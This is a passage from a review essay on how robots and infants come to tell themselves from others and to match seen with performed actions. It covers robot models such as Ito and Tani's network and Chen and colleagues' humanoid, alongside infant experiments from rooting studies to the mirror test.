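Here u is the position of the person's hands as the robot sees them, r is the robot's joint angles, and c is the network's memory of recent events. The hats mark predictions. The last input, p, is the parametric bias, a few numbers between 0 and 1 that select which movement the network produces. During training, the network learns one set of connections for all movements and a separate value of p for each.

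To perform a movement, the program holds p at the value for that movement, and the network generates the joint angles step by step. To recognise a movement, the program keeps the network's connections fixed and adjusts p until the predicted hand positions fit what the robot sees. Because the network predicts joint angles along with hand positions, finding the right p also gives the robot the joint angles to make the movement itself.

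Suppose that p is a single number, with 0.1 for waving up and down and 0.9 for waving from side to side. A person starts to wave up and down while p is at 0.9. The network predicts that the hand will go left, but the hand goes up. The program traces this prediction error back through the network and finds that a lower p would have reduced it. Over the next moments p falls towards 0.1, the predictions improve, and the robot's arms change from a sideways wave to a vertical one. In the experiments, QRIO synchronized with each familiar movement in this way.

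Before training, the engineers tracked coloured balls on the person's hands, converted the positions into positions for the robot's hands, and calculated the joint angles needed to reach them. The network therefore did not have to discover which of its own movements matched the person's. Ito and Tani acknowledge that this avoids the correspondence problem. Their model explains how one network can use a match in both directions, but not where the match comes from.

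Oztop and colleagues also caution against treating such a network as a model of what mirror neurons do. In the robot, p determines the movement, but a monkey's mirror neurons do not determine which action it performs, and monkeys are not natural imitators even though they have these neurons. Ito and Tani suggest that a higher-level mechanism should control p so that the robot doesn't copy dangerous movements. Oztop and colleagues doubt that the monkey's mirror system is an imitation system suppressed by such a mechanism. They think imitation more likely developed later in primate evolution, building on the mirror system.

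### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models inspired by mirror neurons use larger networks and more data, but neither of the two described here goes through an early phase of confusion. In *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took two networks that other researchers had trained separately, one to identify actions in videos and one to control a simulated robot arm. They left both networks unchanged and learned only a linear conversion of each network's codes into a shared space. On new examples, the converted codes could be used to identify the matching action more than 60% of the time. They then trained the two networks together and rewarded them for giving the same action similar codes, which raised accuracy at recognising actions from 71.6% to 74.9%.

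The program pairs a video with a performance when both have the same written instruction, such as "take the steak off the grill". The videos show a simulated arm doing the tasks that the controller learns, so the experiment does not test whether the method can match a robot's body to a human one.

In *Motion Primitive Discovery in a Humanoid Robot via Self-Organising Maps*, Gregor and Farkaš (2026) used a simulation of NICO, a child-like humanoid. From 4,200 recorded trials of seven actions, such as picking up and waving, their program learned to identify which phase of an action the robot was in. It was right 93.9% of the time from movement alone. All of these actions were the robot's own. Gregor and Farkaš write that recognising anyone else's will require further mechanisms to handle differences in viewpoint, size and body, which make up most of the correspondence problem.

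### What each model needs

| Model | Built in | Learned | Does it need confusion? | Physical robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andry and colleagues | Error correction, with the robot's arm out of view | Where its hand appears in each posture | Yes, permanently | Yes |
| *From visuo-motor self learning to early imitation* | A coarse code for visual movement | Links between its commands and the sight of its arms | Partly: it knows only its own movements | Yes |
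| Nagai, head turning | Face tracking and a shared code for direction | Links from seen head movements to its own turns | No | Yes |
| Triesch and colleagues | Reward for interesting sights | Where to look when the caregiver turns | No | No |
| Metta and Fitzpatrick | Four ways of poking | How each object rolls | No | Yes |
| Ito and Tani | The match between the person's hands and the robot's joints | One bias setting for each movement | No | Yes |
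| Seker and colleagues | Random mixing of sight and joint sense | A shared code for both | Partly: it knows only its own actions | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Pairing by written instruction | A shared space for seen and performed actions | No | No |
| Gregor and Farkaš | Seven scripted actions | A map of its own movements | No | No |

Confusing self and other is thus one of several ways to get a robot to respond to another's movement with its own. Models without this confusion need something else to connect the two agents, such as a shared object, a reward or an engineer's calculation. Infants have objects and rewards but no engineer's calculation, and they also have adults who copy them.

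Unlike the blurred-vision robot, the other robots that treat another's body as their own do not go on to separate the two. Baltazar, the humanoid in Lopes and Santos-Victor's *A Developmental Roadmap for Learning by Imitation in Robots*, even starts from the opposite end, attending first to its own body and only later to objects and people. Among these robots, therefore, only the Osaka group's experiments support the proposal that a learner starts out confusing itself with others, then separates itself from them and keeps the mapping.

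## How does a robot come to tell itself from others, and must that come later?

Nagai's 2019 theory is that a learner tells itself from others by how well it can predict them. This is more general than the explanation for the arm-waving robot, which separated its own gestures from the person's because its vision sharpened. The theory is based on a predictor, the part of a learner that estimates what will come next from what the learner senses and does now.

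A newborn's predictor is poor, so almost everything produces error. With practice, the error from the infant's own body falls close to zero, because the body responds to commands almost the same way every time. Other people stay only partly predictable. Nagai suggests that this moderate error keeps infants interested in people, since there is always something left to learn. Objects switch between the two extremes of predictability. A toy may be easy to predict while the infant handles it and much harder the rest of the time.

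Suppose we score an infant's prediction error as 1 when a prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. The error might average 0.05 for the infant's own hand and 0.25 for a father who usually waves back. For a rattle, it might average 0.05 in the infant's grip and 0.45 when the rattle rolls across the floor. If the infant holds the rattle half the time, the rattle's average is also 0.25. To tell the rattle from the father, the infant has to notice how the error changes from moment to moment.

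The rattle is as predictable as the infant's hand while the infant holds it. Nagai accepts this and points to research suggesting that monkeys' brains represent a tool in use as part of the body. A father who copied the infant perfectly would raise the same difficulty.

None of the robot experiments that Nagai describes tested this three-way sorting. Nagai's example for telling self from other is the arm-waving robot, whose program never compares prediction errors. Nagai extended the theory in a 2026 paper, *Embodied predictive processing*. According to developmental-robotics.jp's *Perspective paper authored by Project Professor Yukie Nagai has been published*, the 2026 paper uses robot experiments to argue that mental abilities emerge from interactions among brain, body and environment, and tries to explain why development varies.

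The predictive theory involves a different kind of early confusion. In the arm-waving robot, blurred vision made the two waves look alike, so the robot grouped them together. A learner with an untrained predictor may see both waves clearly but predict both wrongly, and those errors don't link the waves to each other. The theory therefore still needs blurred vision, or something like it, to explain the self-other mapping.

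### Did I cause that movement?

Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, used prediction error to let a one-armed TIAGo robot recognise itself. The robot faced a mirror, a similar robot or a person, and waved its hand left and right with random pauses. Its program estimated whether the robot's arm had caused the movement in the camera image, without using the hand's appearance.

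The program makes two comparisons. One network, which the researchers trained beforehand, compares the speeds of the arm's joints with the directions of movement in the image. It gives the probability p that the arm caused the movement. A second network learns on the spot where the hand should appear for each set of joint angles. The program then updates its evidence that it is seeing itself:

evidence(new) = evidence(old) − ½(e/σ)² + ln p + c

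Here e is the distance between where the hand should appear and where the movement is, σ is the usual size of such errors, and c depends only on σ. If σ is 10 pixels and p is 0.9, an error of 10 pixels lowers the evidence by about 0.6 and an error of 40 pixels lowers it by about 8.1, ignoring c. The program turns the running total into a smoothed probability.

At first the robot failed to recognise itself, because it could not predict where its hand would appear in the mirror. After about ten seconds of learning, its prediction errors fell and the evidence that it was seeing itself built up. The researchers tested the robot in ten random positions, with ten runs in each, and it recognised itself every time.

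The other robot made the same movements with different pauses, so TIAGo could not learn to predict them and concluded that it was seeing someone else. It also correctly distinguished itself from a person who tried to copy it, since any small delay lowered the probability that it was seeing itself. Lanillos and colleagues expect that the robot would mistake a perfectly synchronised partner for itself, and note that people also feel in control of an arm that moves exactly with their commands. The test was easier than most social situations because the program could handle only one moving thing at a time.

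Sometimes the robot's arm followed the partner's hand, which looked like imitation. The program reduces prediction error partly by moving the arm, and it used any hand in view as information about where the robot's own hand was. The robot therefore moved to match the partner, much as the French robots do, even though it correctly classified the partner as someone else. One part of a program can thus treat someone else's hand as the robot's own while another part keeps track of whose hand it is.

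Kahl and Kopp (2018), in *A predictive processing model of perception and action for self-other distinction*, built such a division into their program on purpose. The program writes digits with a simulated pencil and uses the same representations to recognise digits that someone else writes. They trained it on ten handwritten examples of each digit from 0 to 9 except 4, all from one writer. Without a further constraint, the program would act out any stroke that it strongly predicted, so they added a signal that marks one digit as intended and allows movement only for that digit.

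To keep track of who is writing, the program estimates its sense of agency, a, which is how likely it is that it produced the strokes it sees. It compares their shape and timing with those of the intended digit, which gives a match P between 0 and 1. It then updates the estimate:

a(new) = a(old) + K × (P − a(old))

K is also between 0 and 1, and it rises when the program's recent predictions have fitted badly. If a is 0.4, K is 0.5 and P is 0.8, the estimate rises to 0.6. If the next stroke does not match at all, the estimate falls to 0.3.

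When the program wrote a 9 and saw a 9, the estimate rose high. When it wrote a 1 but saw a 3, the estimate rose at first, because the two digits start similarly, and then stayed at about 0.2. The feedback from the simulated pencil's movement was correct both times, so the difference came from vision.

These are single demonstrations, and neither included a second agent. A low estimate means what the program sees differs from what it intended, which could also happen if the pencil slipped. Kahl and Kopp also assume the program has already solved the correspondence problem, because it receives another person's strokes in the same form as its own. In their model, one code serves both acting and watching while a separate estimate tracks who is acting, but the model cannot explain how a learner acquires the code.

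### Which of these bodies is mine?

In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), Yurun Chen and colleagues had a robot choose between two bodies without telling it which was its own or what its body looked like. The task seems circular, because the robot has to know its own body to pick it out, but has to pick it out to know which body to study.

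The robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. A fixed camera stood about two metres in front of it, so the robot saw itself from outside. Existing software outlined each body in the picture. The program then shifted and rescaled the outlines so that position and size offered few clues about which body was the robot's. The only other information the program had was the robot's joint angles and the direction it was facing.

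The program learns by comparing the robot's joint angles with pictures from the same moment and from other moments. The current joint angles should fit one of the two bodies in the current picture, though the program has no label showing which. They are unlikely to fit either body in a picture from another time, because the robot usually moves between the two times.

One network turns the joint angles into a list of 16 numbers, and another does the same for each outline. The program scores how similar each outline's list is to the list for the joint angles. If s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, the first body gets the weight

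w₁ = exp(s₁/0.003) / (exp(s₁/0.003) + exp(s₂/0.003))

and the second body gets the rest. Dividing by such a small number exaggerates small differences. With scores of 0.80 and 0.79, the first body gets about 97% of the weight. The program adds the two outline lists together in these proportions, which gives one list for the whole picture.

It then compares the joint angles with the current picture and with 31 others. If S₁ to S₃₂ are the similarities and S₁ belongs to the current picture, training tries to raise

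q = exp(S₁/0.01) / (exp(S₁/0.01) + … + exp(S₃₂/0.01))

If the program gives most of the weight to the robot's own body, the current picture might score 0.80 and the others all 0.75, which makes q about 0.83. If it picks the person instead, the current picture fits no better than the rest, because the person's posture has nothing to do with the robot's joint angles. Then q is about 1/32, or 0.03. The program does well on the contrast by picking the robot's own body, so it learns to pick it without labels.

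The researchers trained and tested the program separately on 25,667 real pictures of the robot with a person and 9,000 simulated pictures of two identical robots. On pictures held back from training, it correctly identified the robot's own body 99.69% of the time beside a person and 99.50% of the time beside an identical robot. A version that gave both bodies equal weight during training scored 75.09% and 95.78%.

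In the test with identical robots, the program could not rely on appearance, so it must have learned more than to pick the outline that looked like a robot rather than a person. The researchers also compared the robot's joint angles with its own outlines from the same moment and from other moments. After training, the match was much closer for the same moment, so the program had learned to recognise postures as well as a robot's general shape.

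They also tested general-purpose vision-language models on the task without training them for it. In the pictures with a person, GPT-5.5 chose correctly 43% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The 99.69% accuracy is the best result among the settings that Chen and colleagues report. Using lists of 8 numbers instead of 16 reduced accuracy beside a person to 75%, and using lists of 32 reduced it to 93%. The two identical robots moved independently, because the researchers paired outlines at random from separate pools. If a partner were in the same pose at the same moment, it would have the same outline, and the robot could not use the joint angles to tell which body was its own.

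### From telling itself apart to copying others

Once the robot could pick itself out, Chen and colleagues used its choices to train a self-model, a program that predicts which points in space the robot's body will fill for any set of joint angles. To find out how much this depended on choosing the right body, they deliberately replaced some of the robot's outlines with the other body's. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true outlines as a share of the area that the two cover together:

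| Outlines of the right body in training | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.72 |
| 80% | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.90 |
| The robot's own choices | 0.90 |

The model kept the body's main shape when a few outlines were wrong, but it added a faint trace where the other body stood. It hardly represented a body when half the outlines were wrong.

The robot could use its self-model to guide movement. It reached a small lamp in 44 of 50 trials, counting any reach that ended within 10 cm as a success. When the lamp was behind a board with a round hole, 10 of 14 planned movements reached it.

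For the robot to copy a person, separate software first finds 11 points on the person's body in a video, such as the elbows and knees. The program keeps the direction of each body part but adjusts its length to fit the robot. It then searches for joint angles that, according to the self-model, would put the robot's body parts in the resulting positions. Over 50 poses, the average error was 36 mm, or less than 3% of the robot's height. A stand held the robot up because the self-model has no information about balance.

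The robot needed no examples that paired human movements with its own, but people had solved part of the correspondence problem for it. The engineers decided that a human elbow corresponds to a robot elbow, and the pose-finding software could already locate human elbows. Telling itself from others gave the robot an accurate model of its own body, which it needed to use this mapping.

### Does either order have to come first?

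Early confusion between self and other makes the mapping possible in Nagai's model, because the arm-waving robot needs a category of movement broad enough to include someone else's arms. In Chen and colleagues' model, confusion damages what the robot learns, because a self-model has to fit one particular body.

A robot that initially confuses itself with others can find matching gestures without an engineer's list of body parts. But the robot tested learned only six gestures, it relied on its partner's movements looking like its own, and its program had to preserve the early links. Nagai also acknowledges that a learner that doesn't separate itself from others will have trouble taking another person's perspective. A robot that distinguishes itself from others from the start can copy whole-body postures in detail if someone else supplies the match.

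Chen and colleagues suggest that their order may reflect a general principle. They cite research with toddlers by Celia Brownell and colleagues, and say that children perceive the difference between self and other well before they have detailed representations of their own bodies. Even if they are right, this doesn't settle the disagreement with Nagai, because a child could first confuse self and other, then tell them apart, and only later form a detailed idea of its own body.

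Other robots follow neither order exactly. Lanillos and colleagues' robot first checked roughly whether it had caused a movement, and used the result to select what to learn from. It then learned where its hand should appear, and used that to recognise itself more accurately than the first check allowed.

*Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model* (Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared different orders of training. The researchers simulated a humanoid robot that lay on its back under a baby's mobile and moved its arms at random. One part of the program had to reconstruct both the camera image and the joint signals, which pushed it to represent the robot's body. A second part had to reconstruct only the image, and it came to represent the mobile. The researchers trained the first part alone, then both together. Finally,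 they froze what the program had learned and added a layer that predicted how the body would move.

When the body and world parts trained together from the start, the world part took over almost the whole image, and the program separated the two badly. Starting the body part's training earlier therefore helped. Whether the program learned to separate body from world before it learned to predict mattered less. A version that learned both at once predicted the joint signals about as well, though it did worse when it had only vision. Another version, which also let prediction errors change the whole program, was more accurate than the standard one, but the standard one cut the number of calculations by about 98%.

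For this program, learning the distinction before learning to predict was efficient but not necessary. The experiment can't show whether a learner benefits from confusing itself with another person, because a mobile has no arm movements to imitate. Manneschi and colleagues also say their networks are not close analogues of particular brain processes.

In Nagai's account, poor eyesight makes an infant's own movements and another person's look alike. Manneschi and colleagues instead suggest that it may help newborns, who see poorly beyond about 30 cm, concentrate on their own hands. Both effects are possible, depending on how far away the other person is. The infant could confuse its own movements with those of someone slightly blurred, but not with those of someone too far away to see properly.

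None of these experiments shows that infants must follow a particular order. Chen and colleagues' robot never learned to match seen actions with performed ones, so it cannot show that this learning has to wait for self-other distinction. The Osaka group never tested a robot that learned the match while telling itself from others from the start. Joint sense, which worked for Chen and colleagues' robot, could let such a learner keep track of who is moving. If infants can do the same, they don't need to confuse themselves with others at first, even if some do.

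## Are young infants really unable to tell themselves from others?

The robot models start from an old idea in psychology. Jean Piaget held that newborns do not distinguish themselves from the world. The psychoanalyst Margaret Mahler described a stage, from about the second month, in which infants feel merged with their mothers. Martin Hoffman, a psychologist who studied empathy, thought that for most of the first year infants are unsure whose distress they are feeling.

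From the 1980s on, other psychologists rejected this picture. Daniel Stern argued that infants never go through a period of complete confusion between self and other. Ulric Neisser distinguished several kinds of self-knowledge and argued that the earliest comes directly from perception. When a baby turns its head, it sees the whole room slide the other way, which gives it information about itself as well as the room. Rochat and Striano (2000) quote James Gibson, whose theory of perception inspired this view: "One perceives the environment and coperceives oneself." They infer that any animal that perceives and acts flexibly has a self in this sense. Rochat argues in *Primordial sense of embodied self-unity* that forty years of infancy research contradict the older ideas about how mental life begins.

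The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because a baby could perceive its own body as separate and still have no concept of itself.

### Touches and cries in the first weeks

A baby who touches its own cheek feels the touch in both the hand and the cheek, but it feels someone else's touch only in the cheek. To find out whether young infants respond to this difference, Rochat and Hespos (1997), in *Differential rooting response by neonates*, watched five newborns and eleven four-week-olds. They counted rooting, in which a baby turns towards a touch with its mouth open and its tongue moving. The newborns rooted more when the experimenter's finger touched their cheek than when their own hand did, while the four-week-olds rooted more when their own hand did.

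Rochat and Hespos treat both patterns as signs that infants can tell the touches apart, and suggest that learning and new goals explain the reversal. Perhaps, for example, a four-week-old is starting to bring its hand to its mouth to suck it. But five newborns is a very small sample, and a hypothesis that accepts a difference in either direction is easier to confirm by chance.

A more recent experiment adds to the uncertainty. *The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants* (Touraton, 2026) reports on 27 babies born between 24 and 37 weeks of pregnancy. The researchers filmed the babies' responses to an outside touch and to their own touch, which the researchers helped them make, and sorted the responses into four types. One type, opening the mouth or putting out the tongue without turning the head, made up 35.7% of responses to the babies' own touch and 24.9% of responses to the outside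 touch. The other three types showed no significant difference. The difference in the first type remains significant after correcting for testing four behaviours, but it is in the opposite direction from the 1997 result for newborns.

Infants therefore seem to respond differently to the two kinds of touch, but it is unclear why. A baby's fist also feels different from an adult's fingertip, so a baby could respond to the size or pressure of the touch without sensing whose hand it was. Touching the cheek with another baby's hand would be a useful control.

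Newborns can also match what they feel with what they see. KUNC's *Babies seem to know themselves soon after birth* (2013) describes an experiment by Maria Laura Filippetti and colleagues, who stroked newborns' faces with a paintbrush while showing them a video of a brush stroking another baby's face. The newborns looked longer when the strokes on both faces coincided. They showed no such response when the video was upside down, so the effect depended on seeing an upright face as well as on timing. Filippetti concedes that this does not prove the infants identified themselves.

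If the infants took the face for their own, they were mistaken, because it belonged to another baby. Similar stroking can make adults feel that a stranger's face is partly their own. The cue that normally helps people recognise their own bodies can therefore mislead them when someone else's body matches theirs exactly. Lanillos and colleagues expected their robot to make a similar mistake with a perfectly synchronised partner.

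For sound, the best-known evidence comes from Dondi, Simion and Caltran (1999). They played 20 awake newborns a recording of either their own cry or another infant's. Those who heard another infant showed distress on their faces more often and for longer, and they sucked less during the first minute. Another 20 newborns, tested while asleep, reacted similarly but more weakly and slowly.

This counts against the idea that newborns take every cry for their own, since the two recordings should then have had the same effect. The newborns might have found their own cry more familiar, though they had not had long to learn it. As PsyPost's *Newborn brains respond more strongly to crying than to speech, study finds* explains, babies hear speech in the womb but crying only after birth. Recognising a familiar sound does not require knowing that one made it, so the experiment shows that newborns can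 tell the two cries apart, but not that they have any idea of a self.

### Watching their own legs

Movement is closer to what the robots learned. In *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, Bahrick and Watson (1985) sat infants in front of two screens for four minutes. One screen showed the infant's own legs live, and the other showed a recording of another infant's legs. All the infants wore yellow booties. Each infant's live video became the recording shown to the next infant, so the two videos contained comparable amounts of kicking.

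The researchers tested 20 five-month-olds in each of three experiments:

| What the infants could see | Share of looking at the screen that was not live | Infants who looked at it more |
|---|---|---|
| Their own legs directly, with another infant's legs on the second screen | 65% | 16 of 20 |
| The same screens, with a bib and tray hiding their own legs | 66% | 17 of 20 |
| The same, but with an earlier recording of themselves on the second screen | 69% | 18 of 20 |

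The bib kept the infants from comparing the legs on the screen with the legs in front of them. They could not rely on shape or clothing either, because the recording showed their own legs. The only cue left was the match between the kick they felt and the kick they saw. Chen and colleagues' humanoid used the same cue to pick out its own body, but the arm-waving robot could not because it had no joint sense.

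Bahrick and Watson caution that the infants may have noticed the match without taking it as a sign that the legs were theirs, and the experiments cannot rule that out. Watson had earlier proposed that a perfect match between action and effect marks the self, while an imperfect match marks other people. Nagai's theory of prediction error resembles this idea. On Watson's view, a preference for the screen that didn't match would be an early interest in others, though Bahrick and Watson also suggest that the infants may just have found the live picture boring.

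The results for three-month-olds were less clear. As a group, the 29 infants spent 47% of their looking time on the other infant's legs, which is close to chance. But only three of them split their time about evenly, while fourteen looked mostly at their own legs and twelve mostly at the other infant's. This could mean that interest shifts from self to others at around three months, or that some infants kept looking to one side.

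Later work by Philippe Rochat and Rachel Morgan, published in 1995, suggests that three-month-olds can make such discriminations. They showed infants aged three to five months two views of their own legs. Both views were live, so the infants could not use timing to tell them apart. The infants looked longer at a view that reversed left and right than at the view they would have had by looking down. When infants of this age feel a leg move to one side, they seem to expect it to move to that side on the screen.

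The Osaka group relied on a different finding, that five-month-olds have difficulty with a two-second delay. Kawai and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Kazuo Hiraki for this. The finding is compatible with the leg experiments, because an unrelated recording differs from the live picture far more than a slightly delayed picture does.

However, researchers infer this kind of difficulty from where infants look, and infants who look equally at two screens may see the difference and not care about it. The measure was also unstable in recent work with six-month-olds. In Zmyj's *Infants’ preference for delayed visual feedback revisited*, one group showed no preference for a delayed video of their legs over a live one. A second group preferred the delayed video on two occasions, but the strength of an infant's preference on one occasion did not reliably predict its strength on the other. The published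 version, *Infants’ sense of self revisited* (2025), calls the evidence mixed. A single failure at five months is therefore weak evidence that infants' perception of time is blurred. The same instability is also a reason for caution about successes, although Bahrick and Watson found the same preference three times with a much larger difference between the screens.

Infants are also sensitive to their control over things outside their bodies. *Infants are Sensitive to Self-induced Motion in the Environment*, a conference abstract, describes 40 infants aged 5 to 12 months who watched three coloured shapes on a screen. One shape moved with the infant's own head, and the others followed recordings of other infants' head movements. As the title indicates, infants were sensitive to the link between their own movement and the shape's. The shape was not part of the infant's body, so noticing that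 something moves when one moves is only part of perceiving one's own body.

Even a sense of control is hard to establish in infants. In a classic test, experimenters tie a ribbon from an infant's leg to a mobile, and the infant kicks more. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* reviews the continuing debate over whether this shows a sense of agency. One objection is that a simulated agent with no model of cause and effect can produce the same increase in kicking.

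### The face in the mirror

Evidence for a concept of self comes much later in development. In the mirror test, an adult secretly marks a child's face and then shows the child a mirror. The child passes by touching the mark on its own face. Meltzoff puts the usual age for passing at 18 to 24 months and notes that independent laboratories agree closely. Bahrick, Moss and Fadil (1996), in *Development of visual self-recognition in infancy*, give 15 to 20 months.

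Failing the mirror test does not show that a child has no self-concept, because passing requires several other abilities. Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Robot in the mirror*, say the child has to work out that the image is its own, notice something new about the face, find the matching place on its own head, and want to touch it. They programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to do the task by learning what its face normally looks like and reaching for whatever differs from that. Few people would say the robot has a self-concept, so passing is not conclusive evidence that a child has one.

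Practice affects the age at which children recognise themselves. According to Neuroscience News' *Touch and See*, researchers prompted infants to touch their own faces, and those who did so more often recognised themselves about two months earlier than is typical. Part of what babies develop in the second year may therefore be a map of their own face, which they cannot see directly.

Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy*, list research linking the test to words such as "me" and "mine" and to embarrassment, which requires some idea of how one appears to others. Together these changes make the test more persuasive and suggest that children do acquire a new way of thinking about themselves at around this age.

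Infants can relate their own actions to other people's by 14 months. Meltzoff had two adults respond whenever a 14-month-old performed one of six actions with a toy. If the infant shook it, one adult shook an identical toy while the other slid one along the table. The 56 infants looked and smiled more at the adult who matched them. They also tested that adult more, for example by stopping suddenly to see whether the adult would stop. Both adults acted at the same time as the infant, so the infants could not have used timing to tell which one was matching them. They recognised the adult's action as the same as their own, but apparently treated the adult as someone else.

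Oka and Isoda (2026), in *Brain mechanisms underlying self-other distinction for bodily self-recognition*, offer a way to reconcile these ages. They propose that the brain keeps updating the probability that a body is one's own, using three cues: whether it moves when one moves, whether one sees it from the angle at which one normally sees one's own body, and whether it looks like oneself. So far they have tested the model only on simulated neural activity. But the leg experiments suggest that infants use the movement and viewpoint cues by three to five months, whereas recognising one's own face seems to take much longer. Filippetti and Tsakiris caution that researchers still poorly understand how appearance and movement contribute to mirror recognition.

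### Remembering what someone else saw

According to *Vicarious representation*, Victoria Southgate argues that children represent other people first and build their representation of themselves on those representations. Piaget thought the reverse, that children represent themselves first and later model other people on themselves. Southgate's altercentric hypothesis is that young infants give priority to whatever other people are attending to, and that they have no competing viewpoint of their own because they do not yet represent themselves.

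*An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory* makes a surprising prediction about an infant and a woman who both see a ball roll behind a box on the left. If the woman then looks away and only the infant sees the ball roll to a box on the right, the infant should remember the ball as being on the left, where they saw it together.

Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, tested this by showing videos to infants, including 97 nine-month-olds, and measuring how much their pupils widened, a sign of surprise. When a curtain had kept the woman in the video from seeing the object move, the nine-month-olds' pupils widened by an average of 1.5% if the object reappeared where it really was, but only 0.1% if it reappeared where she had last seen it. They seemed to expect it in the wrong place. A group of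 79 eighteen-month-olds briefly showed the reverse pattern after the object appeared, and had also looked towards the correct place beforehand.

According to the hypothesis, the nine-month-olds should have remembered especially well where the object went when the woman had watched the move, yet their pupil responses barely differed between the right place and the wrong one. Tebbe and colleagues point to other experiments in which infants formed no strong expectation when a knowledgeable person was present, but the result is still an exception in a case where the hypothesis should do best. They also found no link with the mirror test among the older infants, though they had too few infants to settle the matter.

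Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues did find such a link. They showed 73 toddlers of about 18 months a series of unfamiliar toys and put each toy in either the child's box or the box of a puppet named Sven. They then showed each toy on a screen beside a slightly altered version and calculated

score = (time on the familiar toy − time on the altered toy) / total time

A score above zero suggests the child remembers the toy. The 37 children who failed the mirror test scored 0.057 for Sven's toys and 0.012 for their own. The 34 who passed scored −0.049 for Sven's toys and 0.044 for their own. The two groups hardly differed in age. In a second experiment, 82 children aged 20 to 40 months remembered their own toys but not the other character's.

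These effects are small. In ten seconds of looking, a score of 0.057 means about 5.3 seconds on one toy and 4.7 on the other. The researchers had predicted that children who passed the mirror test would remember their own toys better, but not that children who failed would remember Sven's better. That finding needs a replication designed to test it.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it does not mean that infants mistake other people for themselves. To make the error in the video, an infant has to notice that the woman is a separate observer and whether she is watching. The infant then remembers the scene as the woman last saw it, without remembering that the view was hers. This resembles emotional contagion, except that the infant picks up the location of a ball instead of a feeling. It also does not amount to understanding the woman, since the infants in Tebbe and colleagues' experiment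 did not use their memory to predict where she would reach.

### Which kind of confusion is left?

The best-supported kind of early indistinction is the lack of a concept of self, which seems to last into the second year. This offers little support for the Osaka models, which assume that infants cannot tell their own movements from other people's by sight. Infants' late success on the mirror test is not evidence either way about that assumption.

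The evidence suggests that young infants do not generally confuse their own signals with those of others. By five months, infants can distinguish their own kicking from another infant's when they can feel their legs move. The evidence for newborns is thinner, but they respond to matches between touch and sight and react differently to their own cry and another infant's.

Infants might still be confused in a narrower way. Like the robots, an infant might group movements by how they look, regardless of who makes them, while its joint sense keeps track of its own. That would be enough for the robot's method, but the infant would not be confused about itself. Meltzoff's 14-month-olds could group movements in something like this way, though by that age they had had plenty of other chances to learn the match.

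### Is a baby's eyesight as poor as the robot's?

The Osaka group set the robot's starting blur as wide as the whole image, which is far worse than a newborn's eyesight. Textbook estimates of newborn acuity are around one cycle per degree, which means that a newborn can make out stripes half a degree wide, or about 5 mm at a distance of 60 cm. Suppose that the robot's camera picture, which is 640 pixels across, covers 60°. Half a degree is then about 5 pixels. The robot's blur narrows to that width when

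640 − 639ψ = 5

which gives ψ ≈ 0.99. Since the robot's vision improved in steps of 0.05, a newborn would already be between the last two of its 21 stages.

The comparison is rough, because the robot's filter blurs arrows that represent movement, while acuity tests use stationary stripes. Infants may combine movement signals over a much wider area than the finest stripe they can see. But the gap is so large that infants' ordinary poor eyesight is unlikely to have the effect the filter had on the robot.

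Timing may place infants earlier in the robot's development than sharpness does. In the earlier example of a five-second recording at 30 frames a second, suppose that infants have difficulty with a two-second delay when the blurred signals overlap by half, which happens at ψ ≈ 0.66. If Hiraki's finding holds up, a five-month-old would be about two-thirds of the way through the robot's development in timing, but would have been near the end of it in sharpness since birth. Because ψ controls both in the robot, no single value of it would fit an infant.

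Missing the delay may also have little to do with vision. An infant who misses a two-second lag might see each movement clearly but forget exactly when it felt its own leg move. That would make it harder to tell whose leg is on the screen, but it would not make two sights look alike, as the robot's grouping requires.

The model could still apply if its blur represents how an infant's brain categorises movements, however well the infant sees. Researchers could test this by showing infants a video of their own arm waving until they lose interest, then showing them another person making either the same movement or a different one. If infants use the broad category that the model requires, their interest should stay low when the other person makes the same movement and recover when the movement is different. The leg experiments cannot answer this because they measured whether infants notice a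 difference between themselves and others. An infant can notice that difference and still see two waves as the same kind of movement.

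## How do people acquire the match between seen and performed actions?

If infants can mostly tell their own signals from other people's, they may never go through the confusion that gave the arm-waving robot its self-other mapping. Yet people do acquire such a mapping. A five-year-old who sees a friend puff out her cheeks can do the same without a mirror. Psychologists have three main explanations, which differ in how much of the mapping is present at birth.

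### Three theories

Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore think infants are born with a solution to the correspondence problem. In their theory, active intermodal mapping, infants represent seen and felt movements in a common code that belongs to no single sense. A newborn who watches her father put out his tongue can therefore compare that sight with the feel of her own tongue and adjust her movement until the two agree. Heyes (2024), in *Imitation*, objects that Meltzoff and Moore say only that the code is neither visual nor based on the feel of the body, and don't explain how it works.

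Heyes's own theory, associative sequence learning, does not require a common code. A child starts with some neurons that respond to the sight of actions and others that help produce actions. The links between them grow stronger when the child sees and performs similar actions at about the same time, and one predicts the other. In *Mesmerising mirror neurons*, Heyes (2010) suggests that children get this experience by watching their own hands, looking in mirrors, being copied by adults, and taking part in synchronised activities such as dance. The same learning process lets a dog connect a bell with food. The child does not need to notice that two actions are alike, and can copy a new action by combining the links for its parts.

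Del Giudice, Manera and Keysers (2009), in *Programmed to learn?*, also think infants learn the links, by a Hebbian rule, but argue that evolution has shaped infants' behaviour so that they reliably get the right experience. Biologists call such reliable development canalisation. For example, ducklings hatched in an incubator prefer the maternal call of their own species even though they have never heard it, but this preference fails to develop if experimenters prevent them from hearing their own calls.

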